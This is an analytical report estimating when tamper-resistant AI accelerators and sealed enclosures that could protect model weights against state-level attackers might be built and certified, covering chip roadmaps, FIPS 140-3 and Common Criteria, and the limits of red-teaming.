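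The SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5 an option by 2028 or 2029. It bases this target on the threat, since laboratories may have automated AI researchers by about 2028. It does not claim that the chips will be ready by then, and it lists the timely availability of suitable accelerators among its open questions.

This goal may be out of reach. From December 2026, there are about 25 months until the end of 2028 and 37 until the end of 2029. CNAS's shorter range is 18 to 48 months. A chip maker that started right away would have to finish near the fast end of that range to meet the 2028 date, or around the middle to meet the 2029 date, and would have little time left for production and delivery. On the longer range of 4 to 8 years, it would miss both dates. The goal can be met only if the easier version of the chip is good enough, or if a maker has already been working quietly for some time.

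### A borrowed range

The most recent figure looks the most relevant. In the July 2026 agenda from RAND and Irregular, Gekker and colleagues give "estimates of 18 months to 4 years of development from leading firms" for tamper resistance against state-level attackers. Their specification includes active detection of intruders, erasure of secrets, hardened enclosures, and defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. If this estimate is right and the work began in July 2026, state-resistant hardware could be ready between January 2028 and July 2030.

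The evidence behind this estimate is thin. Gekker and colleagues cite a chapter by Maria Sommerhalder on hardware security modules, the devices in which banks keep their keys. The chapter is from *Trends in Data Protection and Encryption Technologies*, a Swiss survey of the field edited by Mulder, Mermoud and colleagues (2023). Sommerhalder explains what the modules do and notes that some wipe their contents when they detect tampering. She also describes growing demand from banks and cloud customers, names the main suppliers, and advises buyers to keep spare devices in different places and document how they generate keys. She does not estimate how long any device would take to develop, or discuss AI accelerators. She describes the market for the bank devices as mature, which if anything makes it a poor guide to the development time of something new.

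The range probably comes from CNAS, which gives the same two numbers and uses the same phrase, "from leading firms". CNAS isn't among the agenda's 63 references, so a citation was probably lost during editing. This is an inference from the wording, and Gekker and colleagues may have had another source that gave the same range. But nothing in the chapter they cite supports the figure.

CNAS says the job would take 18 months to 4 years if leading firms did it. Readers of the agenda's version could easily think that leading firms supplied the estimate. That would be much stronger evidence, because a chip designer knows its own schedules, but there is no sign that any chip designer made such an estimate.

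CNAS's range was for tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing on chips that enforce government rules. The agenda also applies that range, without lengthening it, to resisting OC5, RAND's strongest class of attacker. If the newsletter's reading of CNAS's table is right, CNAS itself allowed 4 to 8 years for protection of about that strength. The agenda's range would then end at 4 years, the low end of CNAS's estimate for comparable protection.

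Copying the estimate also moved its earliest date from July 2025, eighteen months after January 2024, to January 2028, eighteen months after July 2026. Nobody argued that the work had become harder in between. Each time someone republishes a conditional estimate without saying whether the condition has been met, the earliest date moves later, and this can continue indefinitely.

The research behind the agenda doesn't supply the missing evidence. Fourteen people at a workshop scored projects for importance, and seven experts later scored them for effort. Neither group scored time. The effort scores do contain a hint, though. Gekker and colleagues calculated the cost-effectiveness of each project as

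cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The secure weight module, a sealed device that would hold a model and run it, scored 35.54 for importance and 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. The denominator of the cost-effectiveness score must therefore be around 1,200, give or take a couple of hundred for rounding. For the most cost-effective project, a public library of security guides, it is about 4. Part of the gap may reflect how many other groups were already working on each project, so it can't be converted into years. But it doesn't suggest that the experts expected the module to take 18 months.

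The agenda describes the complete module only as "likely several years away from production readiness". That is vague, but it is probably the more trustworthy of the two statements. Gekker and colleagues treat the module as a combination of several projects, including a tamper specification that nobody has agreed on and an interface for answers with no settled theory behind it. If "several" means at least three, the module would arrive in mid-2029 or later. They didn't set an upper limit.

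### One attempt at a probability

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives about a 50% chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be commercially available before 2030. This is a forecast in the strict sense, unlike any of the six figures.

The 50% estimate also counts hardware that merely shows tampering, so the chance of tamper-proof hardware alone must be lower, and the chance of hardware that survives a billion-dollar attack lower still. The author starts from CNAS's 4 to 8 years, subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, and gets 3 to 7 years of development from early 2026. That puts tamper-proof hardware between 2029 and 2033, and only 2029 falls before the deadline. The timeline also assumes generous funding and willing chip makers. Most of the 50% therefore has to come from tamper-evident hardware.

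A second number shows what the forecast depends on. If governments neither adopt rules that need such hardware nor coordinate to develop it before 2030, the author's probability falls to about 15%. Let *g* be the chance that governments do act, and *q* the chance that the hardware arrives if they do. Then

0.50 = *g* × *q* + (1 − *g*) × 0.15.

Even if government action made the hardware certain (*q* = 1), *g* would have to be at least 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or 41%. If *q* were 70%, *g* would have to be about 64%. The author puts the chance that allied countries coordinate on secure chips by 2030 at about 35%, and the chance that the European Union requires some form of hardware verification before 2029 at about 25%. Those two events could overlap, and there are other routes to government action, so 41% is not absurd. But the forecast depends mainly on whether governments act. For someone who expects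 them not to, the estimate would be closer to 15%, and lower for the tamper-proof version.

The author also estimated when protected chips could be in wide use. Replacing the machines in major data centres would take another 3 to 5 years after development, for a total of 6 to 12 years, or roughly 2032 to 2037. Adding a year to draft policy moves the range to 2033 to 2038. These estimates are also conditional, since they show what the author thinks is feasible with strong support.

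The author says that the one-year reduction is a guess, and that the probabilities come largely from intuition and feel somewhat high compared with the development times. That criticism is fair, but this is the only published figure that includes the possibility that nobody builds the chip.

### How many separate estimates there are

The table sorts the figures by kind. Where a source gives a length of time, the last two columns show the resulting dates, counted first from publication and then from January 2027.

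| Kind | Source | What would arrive | Time or date given | From publication | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional estimate | CNAS, headline range | Adequate hardware security for chips that enforce rules | 18 months to 4 years | July 2025 to January 2028 | July 2028 to January 2031 |
| Conditional estimate | CNAS, longer range as the newsletter reads it | Fully tamper-proof chips | 4 to 8 years | January 2028 to January 2032 | January 2031 to January 2035 |
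| Conditional estimate | RAND, as restated in the 2026 agenda | All of SL5 | Five years or more | May 2029 or later | January 2032 or later |
| Conditional estimate | Petrie and Aarne | Tamper-evident enclosure | 1 to 3 years | April 2026 to April 2028 | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| Conditional estimate | Petrie and Aarne | Built-in protections that have displaced older chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Late 2028 to early 2033 | Autumn 2030 to late 2034 |
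| Conditional estimate, apparently borrowed | Gekker and colleagues | Tamper resistance against states | 18 months to 4 years | January 2028 to July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2031 |
| Goal | Nevo | Option of SL5, with hardware research at readiness level 5 | 2 to 3 years | 2027 to 2028 | 2029 to 2030 |
| Goal | SL5 Task Force | Option of SL5 | 2028 or 2029 | Fixed date | Fixed date |
| Forecast | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware on sale | 50% before 2030 | Fixed date | Fixed date |

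Of the six original figures, only CNAS's and RAND's judgements are independent estimates of how long something will take. Nevo's and the SL5 Task Force's figures are goals, and the 2026 range almost certainly repeats CNAS's. Petrie and Aarne contributed their own calculation of how long old chips stay relevant, but their 1 to 4 years for changing chip designs is close to CNAS's 18 months to 4 years, and Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report. Authorship overlaps on the RAND side too, where Nevo led the 2024 report, wrote the sprint proposal and was a senior author of the 2026 agenda.

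RAND's five-year estimate covers a whole security programme, so only CNAS's figures are about the chip itself. The documents that give "18 months to 4 years" all rely on one think-tank report from January 2024, which was mainly concerned with export controls. None of the six figures comes from a company that designs accelerators.

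## Estimating the time to design and manufacture the chip

We have no estimate from a chip designer, so we added up the time each step of making an accelerator takes. If work starts in January 2027 and nothing serious goes wrong, a sealed enclosure around an existing accelerator could be in production in early 2029. A new chip with the protections built in would take until 2031 or early 2032. These dates don't include time for certification.

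### From architecture to volume production

All leading accelerators go through much the same stages. Chip makers rarely publish how long each stage takes, so the durations below are working assumptions for a chip with major changes.

| Stage | What happens | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers settle what the chip contains, how its parts connect and what controls access to memory | 6 to 9 months |
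| Circuit design and verification | Teams write the logic as code and lay it out as transistors and wires, while others simulate it and look for faults | 15 to 18 months, side by side |
| Tape-out | The finished layout goes to the factory, which makes the masks that print the circuits | A date, not a period |
| First silicon | The factory makes the first wafers, and engineers package and test the chips | 4 to 5 months |
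| Correction | Engineers fix the faults that simulation missed, with new masks if necessary | 3 to 4 months |
| Volume production | The factory raises output, and assemblers build the chips into servers and racks | About 4 months |

The total times are better supported than how they divide between stages. The overall three years is the second-hand figure that Petrie and Aarne give for major changes at Nvidia. For the later stages, EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's forecast that Google's next accelerator, TPU v9, will have an initial tape-out in January 2027 and first ship 12 to 14 months later, in the first quarter of 2028. Subtracting a year from the three leaves about two years for everything before tape-out.

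Verification takes so long partly because the chips are enormous. AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD Unleashes Instinct MI455X GPU, A 320 Billion Transistor Behemoth*), four times as many as Nvidia's H100. Memory isolation is harder to verify than an ordinary function because engineers have to show that no sequence of commands lets the host read protected data, rather than just that the chip does what it should. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) notes that when designers are late to identify what a chip must protect, the fixes often come after manufacture, when they cost far more.

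### Which generations are already closed

Nvidia and AMD each plan a new accelerator every year, but neither designs one in a year. Several teams work in parallel on different generations, so that roughly

generations in progress = design time ÷ time between releases.

A company that takes three years to design a chip and releases one a year has three generations in progress at once. According to *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* (Lin, 2026), Google is shortening its TPU release cycle to six months. At three years per design, it would have six generations in progress, though some would probably be variants that share most of their circuits. A faster cycle gives customers more frequent chances to get a feature included, but they still have to wait for the chip to be designed.

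For a customer who asks for a new hardware feature in January 2027, the roadmaps look like this.

| Maker | Generation | Expected | Room for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Vera Rubin Ultra | 2027 | None |
| Nvidia | Feynman | 2028 | Probably none |
| AMD | MI500 | 2027 | None |
| AMD | MI600 | 2028 | Probably none |
| Google | TPU v9 | Early 2028 | None |
| Google | TPU v10 | Late 2028 | Perhaps a small addition |

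Nvidia's dates come from Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026), and AMD's come from Günsch's *AMD Instinct und Helios*. The TPU v10 date is the least reliable because it comes from an unverified roadmap described in EconoTimes' *Google’s TPU v10t Roadmap Points to a 512GB HBM5 Design in 2028* (2026).

The last column is an inference from the release dates. A chip that ships in the second half of 2028 has to tape out by about the second half of 2027, so in January 2027 its engineers are already turning a settled architecture into circuits. Unconfirmed reports about Feynman fit this timeline because they describe Nvidia already choosing factories, which a company usually does after deciding what to build. According to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor*, Nvidia will use TSMC's A16 manufacturing process and stack several chiplets (smaller pieces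 of silicon) on top of each other. *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, July 2026) reported that Intel was about to win some of the manufacturing and packaging.

TPU v10 may be slightly more open to design changes, because in August 2026 the industry was still debating which firms would help design it (Liu, 2026, *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*). Google also trains frontier models on its own chips, so its security staff can ask colleagues, rather than a supplier, for changes.

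Makers sometimes change a design late. Nvidia reportedly dropped a version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies (separate pieces of silicon in one package) because of packaging problems (Schilling, *Probleme beim Packaging*). That change simplified the product, but adding something is harder because one change leads to others. An analyst quoted in 格隆汇's *供应链调查：谷歌TPU v9进度略有延迟* (2026) said that one of TPU v9's two cores was delayed by about three weeks, partly because of design changes, and that MediaTek had to modify the other core and the input and output circuits to match.

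Firmware stays open for much longer, but tamper protection and control over memory isolation have to be in the silicon.

A major feature requested in January 2027 could therefore be included no earlier than the generation due in 2030, and only if the customer already has a finished specification. Nobody has one yet, since Thiergart and colleagues left the choice of tamper mechanisms open. If agreeing on the details takes another year, the feature moves to the 2031 generation.

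### Sealing an existing accelerator

A manufacturer could bypass the roadmap by building a tamper-responding enclosure around an accelerator already in production, leaving the chip unchanged. A fine mesh of conductors lines the enclosure's walls, and a small circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. If someone drills through a wall, the reading changes and the circuit erases the secrets inside. Petrie and Aarne also suggest sensors for radiation, lasers, temperature and voltage, with a battery to keep them working if someone cuts the power.

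The enclosure could surround one chip, a tray of several chips, or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design, because they don't have to fit so closely around a particular accelerator. They can also follow standard rack dimensions, which change less often than the chips do. AMD, for example, plans to put new chips in its Helios racks every year.

Cooling is the most obvious obstacle. Nvidia B200 chips produce up to 1,200 watts each, so the GPUs alone in a 72-chip rack can produce about 86 kilowatts of heat, which must escape through walls designed to keep intruders out. Petrie and Aarne describe several arrangements. The mesh could go between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Coolant pipes could pass through the wall, but an attacker could insert a probe through a pipe unless something inside blocked it. Or the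 coolant could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, which avoids the openings but takes up scarce rack space.

**Power** also has to pass through the enclosure wall. This requires thick conductors, because 86 kilowatts at the roughly 50 volts common in these racks is about 1,700 amps. The enclosure also needs filters that can handle very large loads while smoothing the current to hinder side-channel attacks.

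Repair is awkward because a technician who opens the enclosure looks just like an attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of accelerators fail each year. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 19% in a sealed tray of four and about 97% in a sealed rack of 72, with around 11 failures expected in the rack over three years. The manufacturer could include spares, but covering 11 failures would mean buying about 15% more hardware at the start. Spares also suit some designs better than others. Nvidia's rack connects its GPUs through central switches, so the rest can keep working when one fails. Google links its TPUs in a grid, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

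**High-speed links** make it hard to decide whether to enclose each chip or the whole rack. If each chip has its own enclosure, traffic between chips leaves the enclosures and needs encryption. For an H100, which exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power. If one enclosure surrounds the whole rack, the fastest links stay inside, but an attacker who gets through it once can reach all 72 chips.

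Nvidia's trouble with dense racks suggests how easily this work can run late. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's Kyber rack, meant to hold 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, was more than 12 months late and would arrive in 2028 (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to problems with the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the parts of the rack, and adds that Nvidia dropped a stopgap version after customers objected. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but didn't address the Kyber reports (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026). A start-up that tries to fit cooling, power filters and a tamper mesh around a similar rack will have much less money than Nvidia and know less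 about the chips.

Even a perfect enclosure would not change the accelerator inside it, so an intruder in the host's software could still exploit the chip's dependence on the host's processor. Designers could limit the damage by restricting what leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this with a secure network card, since the card handles all traffic between the server and the wider network and operators can replace it without help from the GPU's designers. Because the host could still read the accelerator's memory, a sealed rack would meet the draft standard's requirement for tamper protection but not its requirement that the accelerator control its own isolation.

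### Building the protection into a new chip

A new chip can meet both demands, and the extra circuits would take up little room. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes locking chips against unauthorised use by scattering 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would stop part of the chip from working unless it received a valid licence. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. Chip designers routinely add ready-made blocks from other firms, and Petrie expects that they could add these circuits in the same way.

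Locking a chip, as his circuits do, is easier than protecting weights, though. A thief who wants to use a locked chip has to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them, so each additional circuit helps the defender. But a thief can steal a model from any one of the many places on a large chip where the weights are readable.

Modern manufacturing helps the defender somewhat. Attackers can rewire a chip with a focused ion beam, but Petrie notes that the smallest features on today's accelerators are too fine for most common versions of that tool to resolve. However, a billion-dollar operation may well have better tools.

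Memory is a harder problem. The weights sit mostly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor in the same package. The weights travel between the memory and the processor over thousands of tiny connections, where a probe could read them. Overwriting the MI455X's 432 gigabytes of HBM at 3 terabytes a second, the speed of the H100's memory, would take about 0.14 seconds. Newer memory is faster, but the chip would still need full power during the erasure, and an attacker would try to cut the power first.

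The better solution is to encrypt everything in the memory and keep the key on the processor. The chip then has to erase only the key, which is a few dozen bytes and takes almost no time or energy to erase. But the processor has to decrypt the weights every time it reads them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would use about 11% of an H100's power if its ordinary circuits did the decryption. They guess that developers would normally accept a cost increase of 1% to 2%, perhaps 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% only with strong support from top leadership. Dedicated encryption circuits should use less than 11% of the power, but the designers have to plan for them from the start.

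Memory stacks can include a layer of logic, and Petrie suggests that security circuits in that layer would be hard for an attacker to reach. But a memory manufacturer would have to build them, so the accelerator's designer would need another company to change its product on the same schedule.

In a package with several dies, a maker could put the root of trust and the tamper controls on a separate small die and reuse it in later generations without repeating all the design work. Stacked designs such as Feynman have the further advantage that one die partly covers another. But each connection between dies is another place where an attacker could intercept data. These packages are also already difficult to make, as the trouble with Rubin Ultra and TPU v9 shows, and a tamper mesh inside the package would add one more thing that can go wrong.

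### Two schedules from January 2027

The table shows how the two routes would go if funded teams started both in January 2027. All the durations are assumptions.

| Step | Sealed enclosure | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Part of development | 12 months, to January 2028 |
| Development | 18 months, to July 2028 | 24 to 36 months, to a tape-out between January 2030 and January 2031 |
| Production | 6 months, to January 2029 | 12 months, to between January 2031 and January 2032 |
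| One failed revision | 6 to 12 months more: July 2029 to January 2030 | 6 to 9 months more: July 2031 to October 2032 |

The 18-month estimate for the enclosure is optimistic. It is the low end of the published range of 18 months to 4 years, and Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 3 years for a simpler enclosure that only shows evidence of tampering. A delay as long as Kyber's would use up all 12 months in the last row. The three-year design time implies 24 months to tape-out for the new chip. The upper estimate of 36 months allows for makers that have never built tamper response into an accelerator.

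The year after tape-out is probably long enough for a small correction, which can be fairly quick. In August 2024 Nvidia said it had changed a mask for its Blackwell chip to improve yields, and the press reported a delay of around three months. A flaw deep in the security logic would take longer to fix, since engineers would have to find it, redesign the circuit, repeat much of the verification and wait for new wafers.

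New masks for a leading chip cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than the sales lost to a delay. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). A company is unlikely to hold back a product like that for six months to repair a feature that few customers use. It would more likely ship the chip with the feature switched off and try again in the next generation, a year later. That would move the new chip to between January 2032 and January 2033.

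### What could bring the dates forward

AI tools can speed up the engineering, but they shorten a wafer's time in the factory much less. If they halved the time between specification and tape-out, the new chip would arrive between January and July 2030, 12 to 18 months sooner. Even if that stage took no time, the chip would still not arrive until January 2029, because specification and manufacturing would each take a year. AI could shorten the specification too, but much of that year is spent getting companies to agree.

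Halving the design time is plausible, though nobody has shown it for a secure accelerator of this size. Hasan and colleagues found AI tools for every step of security verification, from listing what a chip must protect to suggesting repairs. They also tried an automated workflow on one module of an open-source Nvidia accelerator, the part that receives configuration commands. The AI identified a possible weakness and wrote tests for it. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 unprivileged requests and passed 30 of them on to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. (The other request used an address that belonged to no part.)

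The result is real, but it covers only one small module. Hasan and colleagues don't claim that products containing the module are vulnerable, since other circuits may block such requests first. They also insist that engineers use simulation or formal proof to confirm whatever the AI produces. This requirement may limit AI's usefulness less than it seems to, because software can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it. Better models could therefore take over much of the work without anyone having to trust them. AI can help less with tamper response, because engineers have to build physical samples and try to break into them.

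A guaranteed government purchase would give a company a reason to start, but for Nvidia it would have to be very large. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about $1.2 billion a day, so an order for $10 billion of secure accelerators would equal eight or nine days of sales. That might pay for the engineering many times over, but it wouldn't necessarily persuade Nvidia to take its best designers off the next mainstream chip. The same order would transform a start-up that makes enclosures. Purchase guarantees are therefore more likely to speed up the sealed enclosure than the new chip, unless the government combines them with rules that every chip maker has to follow.

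### What could push them back

Weak demand is still the most likely cause of delay, because laboratories can't use computing power for training or sales if it goes to encryption. If they wait until 2028 to require that the chips they buy be secure, both schedules slip by a year.

Nvidia may also be hard to persuade right now. Its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and the chief financial officer is interim chief executive. Kerravala thinks Nvidia has shown that it can carry out its existing plans without Huang, but hasn't shown who will set its direction. An interim chief executive has little reason to add an unusual feature to the 2030 or 2031 generation unless a major customer insists.

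Factory capacity is scarce too. TSMC's lines for CoWoS, its method of joining processors and memory in one package, are sold out through 2027, according to *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026). James considers Intel's competing method the only credible alternative, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

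The shortage would affect companies differently. Nvidia, AMD or Google could make a secure chip with capacity it has already booked. If the secure version had lower yields, the company would have fewer chips to sell, which is one more reason to hesitate. A newcomer with a sealed weight module has no booked capacity, so it might finish its design on time and then wait a year or more for a place on a packaging line.

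## Adding time for standards and independent testing

On schedule, production would start in early 2029 for a sealed enclosure and in 2031 or early 2032 for a new chip. The first customers would then have only the maker's assurance that the protection works. Independent testing would add about 18 months if it starts when production does, or about six months if the testers work alongside the designers. Even then, no private company can buy a test that fully reproduces an attack by a state.

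### What buyer, maker and tester must agree on

A contract term such as "must resist a state" is too vague for a chip maker to design to or a laboratory to test. The contract needs measurable requirements. For example, with numbers invented for illustration, it could require the device to erase its memory key within one millisecond of a 0.2-millimetre hole appearing anywhere in the enclosure, at any temperature from −40 to 85°C, with outside power cut. A tester can check this by drilling the hole and timing the response.

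To write such terms, the parties first have to choose the attacks, including the tools, time and number of sample devices the attacker gets. They have to draw a boundary around either the memory and compute cores or only the small circuit that guards the keys. They need a pass mark, since one successful break in 50 attempts could count as a failure or as bad luck. And they have to decide which firmware fixes the maker may release without repeating the tests.

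Because the draft SL5 standard leaves these choices open, two laboratories could order quite different devices under it.

### How FIPS 140-3 treats physical attack

The closest existing standard is FIPS 140-3, which the US and Canadian governments use for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data). Private laboratories test the modules, then the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart review the results and issue certificates. SafeLogic, a company that sells certified software, explains that the standard's four levels differ in physical protection, not in the strength of the cryptography.

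| Level | Main physical demands on hardware | What happens when someone breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Nothing |
| 2 | Tamper-evident seals or coatings, or pick-resistant locks | The break-in leaves a mark |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with sensors on any covers and doors | Opening a cover erases the secrets |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module, and defences against abnormal voltage and temperature | Breaking through from any side erases the secrets |

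Only Level 4 resembles what an accelerator would need. One of the few devices to have reached it, the ENFORCER R1 (NIST *Certificate #3932*), is close in form to the sealed enclosure and erases its secrets immediately when someone tampers with it. It earned its Level 4 rating under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard.

FIPS 140-3 wasn't written with state attackers explicitly in scope. Gekker and colleagues don't explain at length why it falls short against them, but the certificates suggest several reasons. NIST (2025) says that the FIPS 140 series is for protecting "Sensitive Information" and that a certificate is no warranty of the product. The US government has separate processes for equipment that protects classified secrets.

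A product can also be certified at a high level without being tested against important attacks. IBM's 4770 security card received a Level 4 certificate in August 2023, but sec-certs' *IBM 4770-001 Enterprise PKCS#11 HSM Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* lists "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. Under FIPS 140-2, that heading covered attacks such as measuring a device's power use. The card may well have defences against such attacks, but the certificate is not evidence that it does.

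The boundary is probably what is most likely to mislead accelerator buyers, because a maker can submit one small part of a chip. The *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (sec-certs, 2026) lists the cryptographic coprocessors of two AMD processors among the modules under review in August 2026. An accelerator maker could likewise certify only its root of trust and advertise a "FIPS-validated" chip, even though nobody had tested the memory that holds the weights.

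Adding a level for state attackers would take a long time. NIST proposed five levels in its first draft of FIPS 140-3, in July 2007. *FIPS 140-3, Revised DRAFT Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009) went back to four. NIST approved the final standard only in 2019, almost 12 years after the first draft.

### How long certification takes

After a laboratory finishes testing a module, NIST reviews the report and sends back questions. Until recently, modules spent most of this stage waiting for NIST to review them. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that NIST began accepting FIPS 140-3 modules in 2022 and had completed only 19 by about February 2024, when it announced provisional certificates.

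Two more recent modules spent most of their time at NIST waiting for review to begin. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a security chip for Amazon's data centres spent at least 377 days there, with 301 before the review began and 76 after. For an Intel module, sec-certs recorded 341 days, with 250 in the queue and 91 after it.

The queue has since shrunk. NIST had 244 modules in process on 24 July 2026, according to sec-certs, and 182 on 24 November, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Twelve of those 182 were waiting for a reviewer. Eight had waited less than a month, and the other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had waited since 2025. CyberScoop reported an average of 348 days for 30 recent validations, but that figure probably includes modules delayed by the old queue.

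A shorter queue doesn't guarantee a quick certificate. SafeLogic submitted an encryption module on 19 May 2026 and expected approval by the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, SafeLogic and NIST were still working through comments, even though the module is only software.

The laboratory stage is harder to measure. A Google encryption circuit spent at least 683 days on the list of modules under test, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry*, though a company can join that list well before serious testing begins. Estimates for the whole process vary:

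- Lawlor (2025), in slides from a test laboratory, gave 13 to 15 months for Level 1.
- OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, got its certificate about 19 months after releasing the software, as Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found. Customers then had to wait for their suppliers to build it into products.
- ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* gives 18 to 30 months and a cost of more than $200,000. It describes a NIST queue of almost two years, so the upper end is probably too long now.

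It seems reasonable to assume that an accelerator or a sealed rack will spend 12 months in the laboratory and six at NIST. That allows for testing an unfamiliar device at the highest level, and for a short queue. Accelerator makers also have little relevant experience. No Nvidia module appears on the November list, although listing is voluntary and NIST did not display eight of the entries.

Automation could shorten the paperwork, but people would still have to do physical tests such as drilling into samples. NIST has called its validation process "heavily manual" and too slow to keep up with the industry. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft guide to submitting test evidence in a structured form.

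Under **Common Criteria**, the main international scheme, the maker instead writes a "security target" that lists the threats its product should resist, and an evaluator checks the product against it to a chosen depth. Several countries run their own schemes, so there is no single queue like NIST's. As a rule of thumb, evaluations take six months to two years. A deep evaluation of a new kind of chip would probably fall in the upper half of that range, making it no quicker than FIPS.

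Common Criteria has the advantage of rating the attacker's strength, but its scale stops too low, so a chip could pass the most demanding evaluation and still be broken by an OC5 operation. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. In the general method (smart cards have their own table), an attack gets 19 points if it takes more than six months and 8 if it needs experts from several fields. An attack that meets both conditions scores at least 27, and even the most demanding evaluation doesn't require a product to resist attacks that score 25 or more, which are rated "beyond high".

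### The standards work of 2026

Nobody appears close to publishing a test for accelerators that covers state attackers. Most of this year's documents deal with data centres as a whole or with protection against software attacks.

The draft SL5 standard goes furthest. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 adds or changes. They chose that catalogue because high-security organisations already use it and could easily adopt the additions. That should help a laboratory's security department, but a catalogue of controls for organisations doesn't give a chip tester a procedure or a pass mark. The draft is more specific about products that already have a test. For example, it calls for two network encryptors in series, from different suppliers, both meeting at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3.

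The draft also doesn't always provide for an outside accreditor. For buildings, it makes the organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority. If chips followed the same model, a laboratory would certify the chips it buys.

NIST held a workshop on AI data-centre security on 22 and 23 July. The programme (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3, a security framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and an adaptation of the rules for rooms that hold classified information. NIST is therefore hearing about SL5, but a talk doesn't mean that adoption is close. Amazon, Qualcomm and Hewlett Packard Enterprise sent speakers, but Nvidia, AMD and Google don't appear on the programme.

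*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), NIST's draft guide on confidential computing, shows cloud customers how to release a model's decryption key only after verifying a machine's identity and configuration. It describes a prototype that runs an encrypted model on sample health data, and presents this as one possible solution. NIST took comments until 13 July. The guide should make existing products easier to use, but it doesn't call for new hardware from chip makers.

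The European standards body ETSI has published TS 104 033, a specification for AI computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the specification covers isolation between users who share an accelerator, decryption tied to particular hardware, and detection of attempts to extract information from a model. These overlap with the SL5 requirements on software attacks. The article does not list physical tampering among the specification's groups of requirements.

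A tamper specification that covers OC5 attackers is still missing. The new chip's schedule allows 12 months to write one, which is enough for a few companies to agree on a private document. Judging by FIPS 140-3, a formal standard would take much longer.

### Nobody can hire an OC5 attacker

Even if the specification exists and the chip passes every test in it, a laboratory claiming SL5 still has to argue that the chip would plausibly defeat an OC5 operation. Companies can hire red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Gekker and colleagues say that such teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and discloses that it could profit from the agenda's recommendations. Their claim about OC5 is more believable because they are conceding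 a limit of Irregular's own product.

If a commercial testing team fails to break a chip, that is only weak evidence that an OC5 operation would fail too, because the operation can put in far more effort. A strong commercial team of 20 specialists working for a year puts in 20 person-years, while an OC5 operation of 1,000 people working for three years puts in 3,000. Even if only a tenth of those people worked on the chip, they would put in 15 times as much effort as the testers.

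Gekker and colleagues suggest giving testers a head start, including insider credentials, access to the building and full knowledge of the system. For a chip, the maker could hand over circuit layouts, firmware source code and dozens of samples so that the testers skip months of reverse engineering. Testing this way is probably the best use of a private team's time, but the team would still lack techniques that only intelligence agencies know.

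An agency could use those techniques itself, and Gekker and colleagues expect government red teams that draw on intelligence to give better assessments than commercial ones. But few people have the skills. An agency may also hesitate to use its best method on a commercial chip, because once the maker fixes the flaw that method exposes, the agency can no longer exploit it in the same chip abroad. And if the agency announces only that the chip passed, foreign buyers have little reason to trust the result.

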